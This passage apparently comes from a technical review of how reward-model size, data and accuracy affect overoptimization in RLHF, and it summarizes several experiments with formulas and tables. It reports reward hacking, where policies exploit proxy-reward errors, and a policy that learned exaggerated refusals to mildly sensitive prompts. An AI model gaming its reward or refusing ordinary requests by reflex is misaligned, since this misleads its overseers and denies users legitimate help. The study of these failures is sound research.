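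Even so, fresh comparisons helped when the total number stayed the same. Bai and colleagues trained one 52-billion-parameter policy using about 44,000 comparisons of responses from their early models, and another using the same number split equally among responses from the early models, best-of-n selection and policies trained in earlier rounds. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second policy. This supports retraining in general, but the experiment did not test whether the benefit grows with $\log k$.

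### Training against one half of the data and testing with the other

Bai and colleagues tested the effect of reward-model size without a gold reward model. They would have liked crowdworkers to judge the policy throughout training, but this would have been slow and expensive. They used their existing comparisons instead:

1. They split the comparisons into two equal halves and trained separate reward models on each.
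2. They trained policies with PPO to earn high scores from a reward model trained on the first half.
3. Throughout training, they also scored the policies with reward models trained on the second half. These scores did not affect the training.
4. They looked for the point at which the two sets of scores came apart. If the first reward model's score keeps rising faster than the second's, the policy is probably exploiting errors that only the first one makes.

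The researchers ran the test on policies of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. In one set of runs, every policy trained against a 52-billion-parameter reward model, and in the other, each policy trained against a reward model of its own size. Reward models of all seven sizes then scored every policy, giving 49 combinations in each set. Since the zero point of a reward model's scores is arbitrary, the researchers subtracted from each model's scores its average score on a fixed set of several thousand responses.

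In the main example, the two reward models gave the policy similar scores for about 150,000 training samples, after which the one used in training gave it higher scores than the other did. A similar gap eventually appeared in all the runs.

Bai and colleagues concluded that larger reward models are more robust. Their most direct evidence is that policies trained against smaller reward models eventually scored poorly on the 52-billion-parameter test model. They also found that, after 200,000 samples, larger policies generally had higher test scores, and the difference was greater when the test model was larger. This second result shows that large reward models are better at telling strong policies from weak ones, but not that they are more robust to optimization.

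In the runs where each policy was the same size as its reward model, a poor result could come from either model. Comparing the two sets of runs partly separates these causes. For example, one 13-billion-parameter policy was trained against a 13-billion-parameter reward model and another against a 52-billion-parameter reward model.

That comparison still favors the larger reward model, because the judge is another 52-billion-parameter model. Two large reward models with the same pretraining may share errors that a smaller one lacks, and a policy that exploited those errors would score well with both.

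The split can reveal only errors that differ between the halves. The same pool of crowdworkers labeled both halves, and the responses came mostly from the same 52-billion-parameter language models. If the crowdworkers shared a bias, such as a preference for confident answers, the split would not reveal it.

In one comparison from a separate evaluation, a user asks how US presidential elections work. In the better response, the assistant admits that it doesn't know the answer. The worse response is detailed and well written but contains subtle mistakes, and the reward models scored it much higher. A policy that learned to write such answers might get high scores from both halves.

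The small policies' responses were unlike those in the comparisons, and training these policies was often unstable, so the researchers cut some runs short. Responses were also limited to 32 tokens, which leaves open whether the result holds for long answers.

### Overoptimization of the largest reward models

Even a 52-billion-parameter reward model did not prevent overoptimization on some kinds of prompts. Earlier in the project, Bai and colleagues found that many policies gave the same exaggerated response to any remotely sensitive question, such as recommending therapy to a user who expressed mild displeasure. In one 52-billion-parameter run, the policy's harmlessness scores rose to the top of the range covered by the comparisons, while its helpfulness scores stayed well within the range. The policy was overoptimized for harmlessness and probably underoptimized for helpfulness.

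The researchers traced the problem to how they collected the labels. Crowdworkers in the harmful conversations always picked the more harmful response, so the comparisons contained little information about what makes an excellent answer to a harmful request. A simple refusal was easy to learn and scored well. A larger base model can't reliably make up for information missing from the comparisons.

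Crowdworkers also compared snapshots of the final policies from different points in training. The policies improved, but by much less than the reward model predicted. A significant part of the gap arose because the reward model scored single replies at the end of existing conversations, whereas the crowdworkers held whole conversations with the policies. When the reward model scored those conversations, its predictions were closer to the crowdworkers' preferences. So a gap between predicted and actual preferences isn't always due to overoptimization.

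### Reward-model size in practical training runs

Successful training runs often provide little evidence about the effect of reward-model size. For example, Stiennon and colleagues trained policies with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters. Labelers preferred the smaller policy's summaries to the reference summaries 61% of the time, and the larger policy did significantly better. But each policy trained against a reward model of its own size, so the improvement could have come from the larger policy, the larger reward model, or both.

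Bai and colleagues note that OpenAI used reward models with at most 6 billion parameters for InstructGPT, although the project's largest language model had more than 52 billion. A reward model can therefore be useful for training a much larger policy, but this example doesn't show how much a larger reward model would have helped.

In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) trained reward models with 9 and 32 billion parameters on the same data, then used each to train the same 9-billion-parameter GLM4 policy. They did this with both PPO and GRPO, a similar algorithm that judges each response against others to the same prompt. The table shows the policy's average score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science, programming and general knowledge. The policy scored 50.7 before reinforcement learning.

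| Algorithm and responses per prompt | 9-billion-parameter reward model | 32-billion-parameter reward model |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, 4 responses | 52.3 | 53.5 |
| PPO, 16 responses | 53.0 | 53.6 |
| GRPO, 4 responses | 52.0 | 53.6 |
| GRPO, 16 responses | 53.1 | 53.9 |

The larger reward model gave better results in all four cases, by 0.6 to 1.6 points, though some of these differences are small enough that they may be due to chance. With PPO, the larger reward model with 4 responses per prompt also did slightly better than the smaller one with 16. Scoring takes about the same computation in both cases, but the policy generates only a quarter as many responses with the larger model. In similar settings, using a larger reward model may improve results with less computation than sampling more responses.

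On AlignBench, however, which tests general conversational responses in Chinese, the policy trained with the smaller reward model did clearly better. Hou and colleagues suggest that the larger reward model may have fitted noise in the preference labels.

The type of label may also explain why results differed on reasoning tasks. For mathematics and programming, Hou and colleagues trained the reward models to predict whether an answer was correct, and they used comparisons only for preference data. The benefit of size appeared mainly on the tasks with correctness labels, so it is weaker evidence about reward models that learn from human comparisons.

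In these runs, the proxy reward kept rising after the benchmark scores had mostly stopped improving. Hou and colleagues describe a plateau on most reasoning tasks, not the steep fall that Stiennon and colleagues observed. They also found that better reward models improved best-of-n selection much more than the trained policy, so a developer can't assume that a large gain in one means an equally large gain in the other.

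Larger policies gained less from the same reward model, as in the experiments of Gao and colleagues. With a 32-billion-parameter reward model, the average gain on three reasoning benchmarks fell from 4.4% for the 9-billion-parameter policy to 1.9% for the 200-billion-parameter one. Larger policies may already avoid many of the mistakes the reward model can detect. The experiment measured each policy's gain from training but not the distance at which it peaked, so it doesn't show whether the larger policies overoptimized sooner.

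### Methods without a separate reward model

Some methods train the policy directly on comparisons. The best known, direct preference optimization (DPO), starts from the policy that would be optimal under a KL penalty. If $\lambda$ is the price per nat, that policy is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}.$$

Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\lambda\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}+c(x),$$

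where $c(x)$ depends only on the prompt. It cancels when we subtract the scores of two responses to the same prompt, so developers can put the remaining expression straight into the Bradley–Terry loss. The policy then serves as its own reward model.

Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summarization data. They tried DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, at seven KL penalty strengths each, and measured how often GPT-4 preferred the models' summaries to the reference ones. For all three methods, this win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. When the penalty was weak, the best results often came after only a quarter of the training data.

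For a given penalty on moving away from its starting point, the 1-billion-parameter model moved furthest, and it began to get worse almost immediately. The 6.9-billion-parameter model did much better, and with IPO it showed little or no overoptimization. This resembles the benefit of a larger reward model, but the same network is both policy and reward model here, so the experiment can't separate the effects of policy size and reward-model size. The improvement might come mostly from better judgments of quality, since changing the policy's size barely affected overoptimization in the experiments of Gao and colleagues, though their setup was very different.

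Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in *d*, the form they found for best-of-n, fitted about as well as their formula, so the results are stronger evidence that win rates rise and then fall than that the formula's logarithmic term is correct.

Smaller models also relied more on length. Rafailov and colleagues found that a response's length alone predicted the reward implied by the model's probabilities much better for the 1-billion-parameter model than for the two larger ones. Penalizing length directly did not stop the overoptimization, so length was not the only cause.

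Accuracy on comparisons poorly predicted which models would write good summaries. With DPO and SLiC, it had little or no correlation with the win rate. With IPO, the two were weakly positively correlated, but only because larger models had both higher accuracy and higher win rates. Among IPO models of the same size, the more accurate ones did not write noticeably better summaries.

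## How much optimization a reward model can bear

Before optimizing against a reward model, a developer would like to know how far the policy can move before the gold reward starts to fall. Possible predictors available in advance are the number of comparisons, the loss and accuracy on held-out comparisons, and the size of the base model. More comparisons and a lower loss are associated with a higher gold reward after optimization. Accuracy predicts the results of best-of-n selection well but is a poor predictor of policy quality after reinforcement learning.

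### Does equal loss mean equal robustness?

Gao and colleagues trained 12-million-parameter reward models on datasets of different sizes and optimized against each with both best-of-n and PPO. Training on more comparisons gave higher gold rewards and less overoptimization. However, the coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ changed less cleanly with the amount of data than with the number of parameters, so it is harder to predict the peak in gold reward from the number of comparisons.

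For best-of-n, they also trained reward models with every combination of model size and dataset size, and used them to test whether two reward models with the same held-out loss are equally robust to optimization, however they reached that loss. If so, a larger base model helps only by lowering the loss. A developer could then choose between more parameters and more comparisons on cost alone, and could compare the robustness of two reward models without optimizing against either.

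Gao and colleagues plotted each reward model's loss against the gold reward of the responses it selected from 1,000 samples, and found "some weak evidence" for the hypothesis. Their results from repeated training passes also fit it. Making four passes over 2,000 comparisons instead of one left the gold reward unchanged and barely lowered the loss, from 0.686 to 0.684. One pass over 8,000 comparisons lowered the loss to 0.655 and raised the gold reward. But all three losses are close to the chance level of 0.693, so this test provides little evidence about reward models good enough to use.

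Results at a single value of n can't show where each reward model peaks. For example, one reward model might follow the best-of-n formula with $\alpha=0.6$ and $\beta=0.15$, and another with $\alpha=0.4$ and $\beta=0.068$ (invented values). Both give a gold reward of about 0.57 at n = 1,000. But the first model's gold reward peaked at about n = 150 and is already falling, while the second's will keep rising until about n = 15,500.

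There are also reasons to doubt that loss alone determines robustness. Rare errors that optimization can exploit barely change average loss, just as they barely change accuracy. With human labels, the lowest possible loss depends on how often the judges disagree. A loss of 0.61 could come from a perfect model of judges who always split 70 to 30, or from a poor model of judges who always agree. The hypothesis could therefore hold only for reward models tested on the same comparisons.

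### A limit set by the number of comparisons

Gao and colleagues did not find a formula for the effect of more data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. If $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence that the developer allows, the achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\ K\}}.$$

The formula comes from the simplified model described earlier, in which each response has an independent, normally distributed gold reward with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and is relevant to a given prompt with probability $p$. The initial policy chooses among the relevant responses without regard to reward, so its average gold reward is $\mu$. The optimized policy can use all $M$ labels in any way. Its gain over the initial policy, $\Delta$, has two upper limits, one that depends on $K$ and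 one that depends on $M$.

The limit from $K$ uses a standard inequality. For any function $f$ of the chosen response's reward, the average of $f$ under the optimized policy is at most the KL divergence plus the logarithm of the average of $e^f$ under the initial policy. Let $f=t(R-\mu)$, where $R$ is the gold reward and $t$ is any positive number. Because rewards are normal, the logarithm is at most $t^2\sigma^2/2$. Dividing by $t$ gives

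$$\Delta\le\frac{K}{t}+\frac{t\sigma^2}{2}.$$

This holds for every $t$, so we can choose the $t$ that minimizes the right-hand side, $t=\sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, which gives $\Delta\le\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. A larger gain requires the policy to concentrate on rarer responses, and very good responses are so rare under the normal distribution that each further gain of the same size takes more KL than the last.

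The limit from $M$ comes from the number of responses the labels cover, which is at most $2M$. On average, at most $2pM$ of these are relevant to a new prompt. The labels contain no information about any other response, so choosing one yields $\mu$ on average. The policy can't do better than always choosing the best relevant response in the comparisons, or an unlabeled one if none of those is above $\mu$.

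Let $Z$ be the best such response's lead over $\mu$, or zero if there is none. Then $e^{tZ}$ is at most 1 plus the sum of $e^{t(R_i-\mu)}$ over the relevant labeled responses, and that total averages at most $(1+2pM)e^{t^2\sigma^2/2}$. The average of a logarithm can't exceed the logarithm of the average, so

$$\Delta\le\frac{\log(1+2pM)}{t}+\frac{t\sigma^2}{2}.$$

This is the earlier expression with $\log(1+2pM)$ in place of $K$. The same choice of $t$ gives $\Delta\le\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1+2pM)}$.

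Since both limits hold, the lower one applies. The KL budget determines how widely the policy can search, and the comparisons determine how many responses it knows anything about. Aouad and colleagues also show that a policy can come close to the limit. If the developer picks about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses and compares every pair, the labels reveal their complete ranking. For large budgets, the policy can then gain about

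$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(p\sqrt{2M})\}}.$$

Taking the square root of $M$ halves its logarithm, so for large datasets this is at most a factor of about $\sqrt2$ below the upper limit.

### What ten times as many comparisons buys

The formula implies that a developer should set $K$ close to $\log(pM)$. A smaller budget would waste some of the information in the comparisons, and a larger one would risk overoptimization. To use this advice, though, the developer needs to know $p$, and it has a large effect. The table takes $K=\log(1+2pM)$, the point at which the two upper limits are equal:

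| Comparisons | Assumed p | KL budget | Best-of-n with the same KL | Upper limit on the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30,000 | 1 | 11.0 nats | n = 163,000 | 4.7σ |
| 300,000 | 1 | 13.3 nats | n = 1.6 million | 5.2σ |
| 30,000 | 0.001 | 4.1 nats | n = 166 | 2.9σ |
| 300,000 | 0.001 | 6.4 nats | n = 1,600 | 3.6σ |

Increasing the number of comparisons $M$ from 30,000 to 300,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ from 3.21 to 3.55, or about 11%. Doubling $\sqrt{\log M}$ requires raising $M$ to the fourth power, for example from 600 comparisons to about 130 billion.

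The gain in gold reward can rise by more than 11%, because $\sqrt{\log M}$ leaves out $p$. If only one labeled response in 1,000 is relevant to a new prompt, the upper limit on the gain rises by 25% when the number of comparisons grows tenfold. The curves Aouad and colleagues fitted to their experiments also include a constant, so a given percentage increase in $\sqrt{\log M}$ doesn't produce the same percentage increase in reward. The returns still diminish, since ten times as many labels would cost about ten times as much and might improve the policy by a modest fraction.

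### Testing the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model

To test the effect of $M$, Aouad and colleagues used up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average score each proxy reached under their 70-billion-parameter gold model. They fitted curves of the form $a+b\,f(M)$ to the results from ten dataset sizes between 600 and 300,000 comparisons.

For the 0.6-billion-parameter proxies, a curve in $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, compared with 80.3% for a curve in $\sqrt M$ and 57.1% for a straight line in $M$. The $\sqrt{\log M}$ curve also explained 98.9% of the variation at 1.7 billion parameters and 97.2% at 4 billion.

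Aouad and colleagues also generated noisy labels, in which the response with the higher gold reward didn't always win. About a third of the 300,000 labels changed. The fits were slightly worse but still good, at 95.1% for the smallest proxies and 96.3% for the middle size. Noise doesn't change the upper limit, because the proof of that limit depends only on which responses the labels cover. But noise makes the limit harder to approach, because a developer needs more comparisons to recover the same ranking.

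These results rule out rapid growth in $M$, but they support the square root less clearly. At 0.6 billion parameters, $\log M$ explained 99.0% of the variation without the square root and 99.2% with it, a difference that was not statistically significant. With noisy labels, $\log M$ fitted slightly better without the square root. The square root predicted the results significantly better only for the two larger proxies with noiseless labels.

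The two curves are hard to tell apart because they have almost the same shape over this range. If we make them meet at 600 and 300,000 comparisons, they never differ by more than about 4% of the total rise. From 300,000 to 30 million comparisons, $\log M$ predicts a further gain equal to 74% of the rise seen in the experiment, and $\sqrt{\log M}$ predicts 59%. These predictions are fairly close, so a developer planning a larger dataset would reach much the same conclusion with either curve.

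Aouad and colleagues approximated reinforcement learning without training a policy. They gave each of the 8,192 responses a weight that grew exponentially with its proxy reward, which imitates the ideal result of training with a KL penalty. The results followed the same trend as best-of-n. But this method can only reweight responses that the initial policy wrote, and its KL divergence from that policy can't exceed $\log 8192$, or about 9 nats. PPO can go much further, so it may encounter reward-model errors that this test can't reveal.

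Real gold rewards also weren't normally distributed. The researchers examined four prompts, and each distribution had a longer tail of bad responses than of good ones. If this is typical, very good responses are rarer than the theory assumes, and searching for them should raise the reward less than the theory predicts. The formula still fitted the results, so its good fit doesn't confirm every assumption behind it.

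### Why a pretrained model can learn about responses it hasn't seen

The theory's least realistic assumption is that the rewards of different answers are independent. If they were, labeling one answer as better because it cites the right date would not help to judge another answer that gives the same date in different words.

The experiment contradicts this assumption. None of the test prompts appeared in the training data, and the policy generated new responses to them, so almost none of the candidates can have appeared in the comparisons. If we take the theory literally, $p$ and the possible gain are both practically zero, yet the gold reward rose. All of that improvement must have come from the proxies' ability to generalize, for which the theory has no mechanism. Aouad and colleagues describe $p$ as a stylized measure of how well comparisons carry over between prompts, which is a reasonable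 interpretation, but it means a developer can no longer count $p$.

Pretrained models can generalize because they represent responses by features that many responses share. Suppose the gold reward were a weighted sum of 50 features that the base model already computes, such as whether the answer is on topic and whether its arithmetic is right. The comparisons would only need to determine the 50 weights. With those weights, the reward model could score any response, even one unlike those in the comparisons. The limit from $M$ would no longer apply, leaving only the limit from $K$. That limit would remain because its proof doesn't require different responses to have independent rewards.

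Real reward models fall between these extremes because only some of what judges care about is easy to express in features the base model has learned. A larger base model probably computes more of the relevant features, so it should learn about more responses from each comparison. In the formula, this would act like a higher $p$. Since $p$ and $M$ appear only as a product, doubling $p$ has the same effect as doubling the number of comparisons.

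The early accuracy fits have a similar structure. Doubling the base model's size improves accuracy as much as multiplying the data by a fixed factor, 3.1 for summaries and 1.4 for helpfulness. With 30,000 comparisons and a $p$ of 0.001, those factors would raise the upper limit on the gain by only 13% for summaries and 4% for helpfulness. These percentages are rough estimates, because nobody has shown that factors fitted to accuracy also apply to gold reward after optimization.

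### Accuracy predicts selection better than training

Many developers choose a reward model by its accuracy on a public benchmark, which is reasonable for best-of-n. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* notes that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for this method, because selection depends only on which response ranks highest.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 responses from the same 8-billion-parameter policy, on seven tests of mathematics, programming, general knowledge and following instructions. The reward models' scores on the paper's benchmark had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the answers they picked. But picking the best of 16 applies only 1.8 nats of optimization, so a high score doesn't guarantee that a reward model will still pick well from thousands of responses.

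Accuracy predicted PPO results much less well. Malik and colleagues trained the same policy, which initially averaged 54.1 on nine tests, against 17 reward models. Reward models with low benchmark scores produced worse policies, but those that scored anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similar policies, with average scores of around 60.

The reward model's origin mattered more than its benchmark score. Malik and colleagues' policy was a version of Tulu 3, a family of models built on Llama 3.1. The policy did much worse with a reward model built on a different descendant of Llama 3.1, even one near the top of the benchmark. Results also dropped when the reward model's training prompts differed from those used in PPO. A larger reward model from another family could therefore be a worse choice than a smaller one that shares the policy's origins.

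Malik and colleagues found that larger reward models generally scored higher. Among those built on the same instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1, the best 70-billion-parameter model scored 76.1 and the best 8-billion-parameter model scored 72.8. A developer who uses best-of-n could reasonably expect to benefit from that difference, but the results give less reason to use the larger model for PPO.

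They also reported the best checkpoint from each training run, so the experiment measures the policy's peak quality but not how long that quality lasts as training continues. Two reward models could have produced equally good policies at their peaks even if one tolerated far more optimization.

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that, among top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlate with worse policies after training. The researchers say this pattern is recent and emerged as reward models improved. Developers may have begun tuning their reward models to the benchmark, which would be another example of Goodhart's law.

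### A reward model also has to separate responses

In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues offer an explanation for why accuracy isn't enough in reinforcement learning. They define reward variance as the variance of the scores a reward model gives to one policy's responses to the same prompt. If the scores are almost equal, training only weakly favors one response over another, so the policy barely changes.

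Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to improve the policy by a given amount grows at least in proportion to

$$(\text{average reward variance})^{-1/3}.$$

If the variance falls to an eighth of its value, this minimum time doubles. The result holds for any measure of reward, including the gold reward, no matter how accurate the reward model is.

To test this, the researchers trained five reward models on comparisons labeled by a gold reward model. The five shared a base model but were trained on different mixtures of comparisons. Some compared the initial policy's own responses, and the rest compared responses from UltraFeedback. A sixth reward model ranked responses exactly as the gold one did, but its scores were closer together. The researchers put all the scores on the same scale, then used each reward model to train a 2.8-billion-parameter policy.

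| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of comparisons from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect ranking, squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward model | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

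The perfectly accurate reward model whose scores were squeezed into a narrow range improved the policy much more slowly than the less accurate ones. For the first couple of passes through the prompts, training on one of the proxies raised the gold reward faster than training on the gold reward directly. After one pass, the increase in gold reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.40 with accuracy on both kinds of responses together. The average of variance and accuracy was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.94.

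One reward model, which was perfectly accurate and had the lowest variance by design, pulls the correlation down, so the negative value doesn't mean that accuracy is harmful. Among the five that learned from comparisons, variance and accuracy on the policy's own responses rose together, so it's impossible to tell from those five which one mattered.

The advantage of high variance was also temporary. With longer training, gold reward leveled off sooner for policies trained on the proxies than for those trained on the gold reward model, and in some cases it could fall. Policies trained on more accurate reward models typically reached a given gold reward with less KL divergence. Variance mainly affects how quickly the policy improves, while accuracy has more influence on how far it can improve.

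Reward variance depends on the policy as well as the reward model. When Razin and colleagues tried four public reward models on several policies, the best one differed between policies. The reward model with the lowest RewardBench score, 65.4, had the highest variance for every policy. It raised the proxy reward the most, but it was too inaccurate to produce the highest gold reward.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of size, but they do suggest a simple check for a developer considering a larger reward model. The developer can sample several responses to each prompt from the actual policy, score them with both reward models on a common scale, and see whether the larger model separates them as well as the smaller one does. If it doesn't, its better accuracy may not improve the policy in a short training run.

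### The "accuracy paradox"

*The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) makes the stronger claim that moderately accurate reward models train better policies than highly accurate ones. The researchers trained three sizes of T5, an older Google language model, to write long answers to factual questions. Separate reward models scored the answers for relevance, factual accuracy and completeness. To vary their accuracy, the researchers saved the reward models at different points in training. Those that scored factual accuracy, for example, ranged from 64% to 77% accurate. For all three qualities and all three sizes of T5, the best policies came from reward models in the middle of the accuracy range.

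The result is weaker than its name suggests. Chen and colleagues judged the policies with three other reward models, which were only 70% to 78% accurate. On each quality, the judge was less than 2 percentage points more accurate than the best reward model used for training, so it could easily miss a small improvement or reward a flaw. They also picked the highest result across different reward models and training lengths, and when the differences are small, chance can decide which result is highest.

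Chen and colleagues suggest that highly accurate reward models may cause overfitting. But they measured accuracy on test data, where an overfitted reward model should do worse. A more plausible cause would be a reward model whose scores vary little across the policy's responses. In two of the three tasks, the best reward models gave scores that varied more than those of the most accurate ones.

All the reward models had the same architecture and size, which Chen and colleagues list as a limitation. Their results therefore support testing a reward model by training a policy with it, but not preferring a small base model.

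### Not every error does the same damage

Accuracy counts every wrong ranking equally, but some errors affect training far more than others. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, work out which ones matter by following how probability moves between responses during training. They consider a policy with a single prompt and a fixed list of possible responses. In the simplest case, training changes a response's logit (the number that determines its probability) at the rate

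$$\pi(y)\left[r(y)-V\right],$$

where $\pi(y)$ is the response's current probability, $r(y)$ is its proxy reward and $V$ is the policy's average proxy reward. Responses that score above average become more likely, and common responses change faster than rare ones.

Errors on very rare responses therefore have little effect early in training. Best-of-n, by contrast, can select a rare, overrated response immediately if one turns up in a large batch. But in Shang and colleagues' proof, for an error on a response to be harmless, the response's probability must be below a threshold that shrinks exponentially with training time. A reward model can thus seem safe in a short run and still contain errors that a longer run would exploit.

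Some errors can speed up learning. Suppose a policy gives a bad answer 39% of the time, a mediocre answer 60% of the time and an excellent answer 1% of the time, with gold rewards of 0, 0.6 and 1. The average reward is 0.37. By the formula, the mediocre answer's logit grows at a rate of 0.138 and the excellent answer's at only 0.006, so the policy first becomes consistently mediocre. If the proxy wrongly scores the mediocre answer 0, the average falls to 0.01 and only the excellent answer gains probability. Shang and colleagues prove that without such an error, the policy can stay near mediocre answers for an arbitrarily long time.

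They used this theory to design versions of accuracy that give less weight to harmless errors. Across Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, these versions usually predicted the quality of the trained policy better than ordinary accuracy, but the correlation was sometimes still weak. The theory suggests that a developer comparing two sizes of reward model should look at where the larger one is more accurate. Fixing errors on responses that the policy often writes will affect training early on, while fixing errors on rare responses matters more for long runs and large batches.

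### Two judges with the same accuracy

In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) give an example in which a reward model's accuracy did not predict how well it would train a policy. They compared two reward models that write out their reasoning before choosing the better response, Qwen3-14B and the larger RRM-32B. The models' accuracy differed by less than 1 percentage point on each of three benchmarks. The researchers then used each model to train the same 8-billion-parameter policy, and the proxy reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of general ability, science, programming and following instructions, but the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

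Lai and colleagues attribute this to correct choices made for bad reasons. In one example, a user is upset about a failed presentation. The reward model correctly chooses a sympathetic reply over a clinical one, but the reason it outputs is that the better reply uses bullet points. A policy trained on such judgments could learn to write bullet points instead of being sympathetic. Depending on the benchmark, the reasons given for 37% to 62% of the larger model's correct choices didn't match a reference explanation, compared with 20% to 40% for the smaller model.

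Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote the reference explanations and also judged whether each model's reasons matched them. Lai and colleagues checked its judgments against human annotators', but Gemini's own explanations had the lowest mismatch rate of any model they tested. The measure may therefore partly reflect how closely a model's reasoning resembles Gemini's. The successful reward model also came from the same Qwen3 family as the policy, which may have helped, given Malik and colleagues' findings about shared origins.

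The two reward models in this comparison differed in training as well as size, so the comparison doesn't show that larger reward models are less robust. Within the Qwen3 family, the 14-billion-parameter model was more accurate than the 8-billion-parameter one and less likely to give mismatched reasons. But when Lai and colleagues trained the larger model further by rewarding correct choices regardless of the reasons, its accuracy rose slightly on all three benchmarks while its rate of mismatched reasons rose by 7 to 9 percentage points. Rewarding it only when both the choice and the reasons were right reduced that rate to between 15% and 29%, and policies trained with such reward models did better.

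## Scoring episodes unlike the labeled ones

An expert labels a small share of the episodes, and the reward model scores the rest. Its accuracy depends on how the unlabeled episodes differ from the labeled ones, and a larger base model helps with some differences more than others.

### Three kinds of unlabeled episode

Unlabeled episodes fall into three groups:

- Familiar episodes come from the same tasks and the same policy as the labeled ones. If an expert grades a random tenth of a batch of short reports, the other nine tenths are familiar.
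- Optimized episodes come from a policy that has already been pushed toward high scores from the reward model, by training or by best-of-n selection. The tasks are the same, but the responses have changed.
- New-task episodes come from harder tasks or from a different domain. Long reports are an example if the expert has graded only short ones.

Held-out accuracy directly measures performance on episodes like the labeled ones, so the learning curves for model size and number of comparisons apply to them. On these episodes, the gap between two scores also indicates how likely people are to prefer the higher-scoring response. Bai and colleagues found that reward models trained only on helpfulness comparisons were very well calibrated. For example, a score difference of 1.1 implies a 75% chance that crowdworkers prefer the higher-scoring response, and they preferred it about 75% of the time.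 Reward models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness were slightly underconfident.

The overoptimization curves give the average gold reward at each distance from the initial policy, so they don't show whether the reward model ranks individual optimized episodes correctly. If the model overrated every response from the policy by one point, the curves would show a large gap between proxy and gold reward, but its rankings would still be perfect.

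Neither measurement covers episodes from new tasks. Held-out comparisons usually come from the same tasks as the training comparisons, and Gao and colleagues' curves come from optimizing responses to the same sort of prompt. Evidence about new tasks has to come from experiments that change the task.

### Accuracy on optimized episodes

Reward models are less accurate on responses from trained policies, as Bai and colleagues found when they retrained theirs. In Stiennon and colleagues' summarization project, the reward models agreed with labelers on 62% of comparisons between summaries from trained policies.

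The lower accuracy could mean that the responses are unfamiliar, or just closer in quality and harder for anyone to tell apart. The same ambiguity affects Bai and colleagues' finding that accuracy fell when both responses scored highly. A developer could separate the two explanations by having two judges label the same pairs. The pairs are harder if the judges also agree less often than before, but if they agree just as often, the reward model has got worse at judging them.

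In either case, the scores become less useful as the policy improves. Bai and colleagues expected diminishing returns from further reinforcement learning once a policy reached high scores, and gave this as a reason to keep collecting comparisons from the latest policy.

Without training on comparisons, a larger language model does not solve this problem. Stiennon and colleagues also tried judging summaries by the probability a language model assigned them. On summaries from trained policies, these judgments agreed with labelers at most 50% of the time, and a larger model did not reliably help.

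### From Reddit posts to news articles

Stiennon and colleagues tested their Reddit-trained reward models on summaries of news articles. They also tested whether the models scored a summary higher after labelers made small edits to improve it, and whether the models scored a correct summary higher than one that swapped the roles of the people involved.

| Test | 1.3-billion-parameter reward model | 6.7-billion-parameter reward model | People |
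|---|---|---|---|
| News summaries | 62.4% | 66.5% | 66.9% |
| Small improvements | 79.4% | 82.8% | 84.1% |
| Swapped roles | 92.9% | 97.2% | Not given |

The larger model was better on every test. On news, its accuracy was 4.1 percentage points higher for about 2.4 doublings in size, or 1.7 points per doubling, close to the 1.8 that Stiennon and colleagues found on Reddit summaries. The larger base model seems to have raised accuracy on both kinds of text by a similar amount, without narrowing the gap between them. This is a rough estimate because it rests on only two models and one new domain.

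The 66.9% figure for people is how often two labelers agreed on the news summaries. The larger reward model nearly matched it, but by the earlier formula the maximum accuracy could be as high as about 79%.

A reward model can also make a systematic error despite a good overall score. When an improvement made the summary shorter, the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model preferred the improved version only 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for people. Stiennon and colleagues don't give the smaller model's figure in their main results, so we can't tell from them whether model size reduced this bias. Wang and colleagues' work on forum votes suggests that it can, since their larger models relied less on length.

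News summaries are a mild test because the task is still summarization. Changing what counts as a good response is a much harder test. Bai and colleagues found that reward models trained mainly to judge helpfulness did much worse than chance at judging harmlessness, and vice versa. A plausible reason is that the most helpful answer to a harmful request is often the most harmful one.

A change in who writes the responses can also cause confident errors. Bai and colleagues tested their 52-billion-parameter reward model on a separate set of comparisons about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. It was right on 86% of them, above a reported human average of 75%. It was confidently wrong on three, each of which paired an honest admission of ignorance with a polished answer containing misleading information, like the account of US elections described earlier.

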